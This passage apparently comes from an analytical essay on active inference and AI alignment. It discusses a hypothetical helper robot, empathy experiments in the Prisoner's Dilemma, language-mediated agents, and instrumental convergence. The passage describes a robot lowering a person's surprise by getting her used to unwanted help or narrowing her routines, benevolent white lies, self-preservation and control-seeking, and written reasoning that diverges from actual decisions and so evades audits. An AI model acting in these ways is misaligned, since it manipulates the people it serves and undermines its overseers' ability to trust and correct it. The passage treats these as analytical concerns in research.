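The result also depends on what counts as an observation. If o includes her "yes" or "no", the robot helps without asking. The score uses only h to predict o, and h does not determine her answer, so including it adds 0.67 nats of ambiguity and raises the score for asking to 1.72. The formula treats her answer as noise even though it is exactly the information the robot needs. A designer could fix this by keeping her wish in the formula as a hidden state.

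Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, value an answer directly by how much it is expected to reduce the agent's loss. Under their rule, the agent should ask if that reduction is larger than the penalty for asking. On the stairs, the expected harm is 1.50 nats if the agent acts now and 0.51 if it acts on her answer. The reduction of 0.99 is larger than the penalty of 0.54, so the agent should ask. Dutta and colleagues tested seven language models in games of Twenty Questions with 25 to 300 possible items, and compared them with the best possible questioner. The games tested how efficiently the models gathered information, but nobody's welfare depended on the result.

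### Lowering surprise without helping

The robot can lower −ln P′(d′) by changing what happens to the woman or by changing her model. The formula doesn't specify whether the robot should judge future harm by her current model or her future one. If it uses her future model, it can reduce the harm by getting her used to unwanted help. Once she gives such help a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.05, the harm drops from 3.00 nats to 0.05. Using her current model would exclude this solution, but it would also mean judging harm to a student by the expectations she had before taking a course.

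Designers of conversational software already use objectives with a similar loophole. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) scores an assistant's possible replies by how much they would reveal about the user and by how well the user's expected response fits a preference distribution. An assistant that uses this score can get the preferred responses from the user either by serving the user well or by influencing what the user says.

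Narrowing a person's life can also lower her surprise. Suppose she spends 40 per cent of her evenings watching television and 20 per cent each on choir, cards and walking, and her model matches these frequencies. Her average surprise is 1.33 nats an evening. If the robot arranges for her to watch television every night, her surprise drops to 0.92 nats at first and approaches zero as she gets used to the routine. The formula rules this out only if her model makes a week of identical evenings improbable and she keeps that expectation. Friston's answer to the dark-room problem relied on the same kind of expectation.

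The formula excludes plain injury and neglect if the person's model makes them improbable and the robot foresees them. Its treatment of death is less clear. A violent death is very surprising, but a dead person receives no more data, and the formula doesn't specify how much harm to count afterwards. The designer would have to choose that amount, as the designers of the food-seeking agents had to choose the penalty for starving.

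Da Costa and colleagues identify two further problems. A benevolent robot may deceive people for their own good, as with white lies. It also judges harm through the person's model, so it looks only as far ahead as it thinks she does. A robot looking after a toddler might ignore any danger more than a few minutes away. Da Costa and colleagues expect this to matter less when the robot serves several people, since it would then adopt the longest of their horizons. They add that they are far from able to implement the laws beyond toy examples.

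### Concern for others in a repeated game

The closest experiment so far used the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, gave each agent the score

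G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where G_self is minus the points the agent expects for itself, G_other is minus the points it expects for its partner, and λ is the weight on the partner's interests.

Two agents that learned to predict each other almost never both cooperated when λ was zero, but with the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Understanding another agent was therefore not enough to produce concern for it, which supports Da Costa and colleagues' decision to put the concern into the preferences.

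But the concerned agents were easy to exploit. Paired with a selfish partner, an agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating and fell behind by about 5 points a round, although it could predict a constant defector almost perfectly. If the partner is certain to defect, cooperating earns the agent 1 point less than defecting would and earns its partner 4 more, which is worthwhile at any λ above 0.2. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that future agents should adjust their concern to how the partner behaves.

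A First Law robot has no interests of its own, so its λ is effectively 1. Anyone who was upset enough by a refusal could get it to do almost anything. The experiment does not test the rest of the proposal. The researchers supplied the payoffs, so the agents did not have to work out what their partners valued, and harm meant lost points rather than surprise.

### Beliefs and preferences in plain language

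*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) replaces the tables A, B, C and D with sentences so that people can read the agent's model. A large language model writes and revises these sentences. A transition might read "Applying the 'rotate' operation transforms patterns clockwise by 90 degrees". A preference might be for the simplest solution that passes every test.

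The agent also estimates free energy in words. The language model assesses its performance using two equivalent formulas for variational free energy, repeating this until the two assessments agree. It ranks plans in the same way, using two versions of expected free energy. Requiring agreement would catch some reasoning errors, but it would not show that the beliefs are true, since the model could make the same mistake in both assessments.

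Many such agents form a hierarchy, in which preferences pass down from human values at the top and error reports pass up. Wen argues that a fault in one agent could not spread without approval from the level above. Wen also proposes writing unchangeable safety rules into the agents' prompts, but these rules can be no more reliable than the language model that processes them.

Wen has not tested any of this. He describes the work as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical. He plans to test the agents on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a program has to infer the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. He would also measure how well the agents accept correction, whether their preferences drift, and how closely their reasoning resembles a person's. He warns that reasoning in language may take too much computation, that large hierarchies may be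 hard to coordinate, and that other research challenges his assumption that natural language makes an agent more transparent.

### Whether a readable model is safer

*Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for explicit models. An observer can look up what an active-inference agent believed, what it preferred and how it scored its options. Because the rule for choosing actions is known, any strange behavior must come from a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a mistaken assumption in the model. A person could then correct the faulty part.

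This works well for small models with labelled variables. AXIOM's researchers, for example, found that it was sorting objects by colour and could tell it to stop. In larger models, the numbers may be explicit but not understandable. Wen, who also favours active inference, considers numerical preference tables for complex environments no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. Even when an entry is readable, its consequences aren't clear from reading it alone. Every symbol in the First Law has a clear meaning, but it takes some arithmetic to discover that the robot may treat a useful answer as noise.

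Sentences are easier to read than tables, but they may not describe what determines the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a locked door. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the model committed to a move in writing, and in 99.87 per cent of these its choice had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

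The written reasoning still had some influence. When Okcu and colleagues replaced it with reasoning from another decision, the forced choice tended to follow the new text. In Wen's design, written beliefs would therefore probably affect the agent's behaviour, but someone who read only those beliefs could miss a decision the language model had already made. Editing a belief and testing whether the action changes as expected would be a better check than reading the belief.

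### Long horizons and control

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and control, because these help with almost any goal. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher on active inference and AI alignment, equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. Active inference does not fix how far ahead an agent should plan, and an AI system might run indefinitely. Total expected free energy over an endless future has no finite value, but the agent can keep improving its prospects by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. On this view, the agent has a reason to seek more control whatever its preferences are.

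Wilson and colleagues provide some support with a small maze. Cheese is on the left or the right, an electric shock is on the other side, and the agent cannot leave either side once it enters. A cue at a third location reveals where the cheese is. They measure control by empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. At the start, cheese and shock are equally likely on either side, so the agent's three actions give it only two distinguishable options, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The agent gained this control by minimising expected free energy, without being instructed to seek control.

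The agent then enters the side with the cheese, where its empowerment is zero. It gives up all its control because it prefers cheese. An agent that preferred to see the same thing repeatedly would enter a trap at once. Preferences therefore determine whether control is worth keeping, so Leventov goes too far in equating the two ideas.

Two philosophers question the inference that agents will probably pursue power because power would help them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom makes this inference. J. Dmitri Gallow discusses an imaginary agent called Sia and finds two opposing biases. One favours early actions that leave more choices open, because they belong to more of the possible plans. The other counts against these actions, because those plans leave more to chance. Gallow does not know which bias is stronger.

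Leventov's argument is stronger for the First Law robot than for the maze agent, because the maze agent's task ends when it reaches the cheese, whereas the robot always has more harm to prevent. Da Costa and colleagues themselves derive self-protection, a standard example of instrumental convergence, from the First Law. Wen also expects his agents to budget and share resources, preserve themselves and build reputations. He would limit these behaviours by requiring the agents to state such aims in plain language and by auditing their records, which works only if the statements match what the agents do. A designer can also limit the planning horizon, but the robot would then ignore harm beyond it.

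### Shared models or shared goals

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), Leventov also argues that people should worry less about whether an AI system shares their goals. He treats goals as tentative predictions within plans, and an agent can drop a goal at any step. He thinks it is more important for people and AI systems to share methods of reasoning, including ethics, then scientific theories, and then facts. If they do, they should arrive at the same plans. For example, instructing an AI system to make people happy is risky unless both sides agree on what happiness is, how to recognise it and what one may do to bring it about.

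A commenter objected that two copies of one agent would have to compete if there were only enough resources for one. Leventov conceded that this was "a valid caveat". Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, selfish agents that had the same design and predicted each other well still defected.

Leventov could reply that those agents lacked a shared ethics. But if a shared model has to include agreement about whose interests count, it already includes much of what people usually mean by shared goals. His more useful point is that a good goal does not make up for bad beliefs. A robot that wants the woman on the stairs to have what she wants will still take the box from her if it wrongly assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting help.
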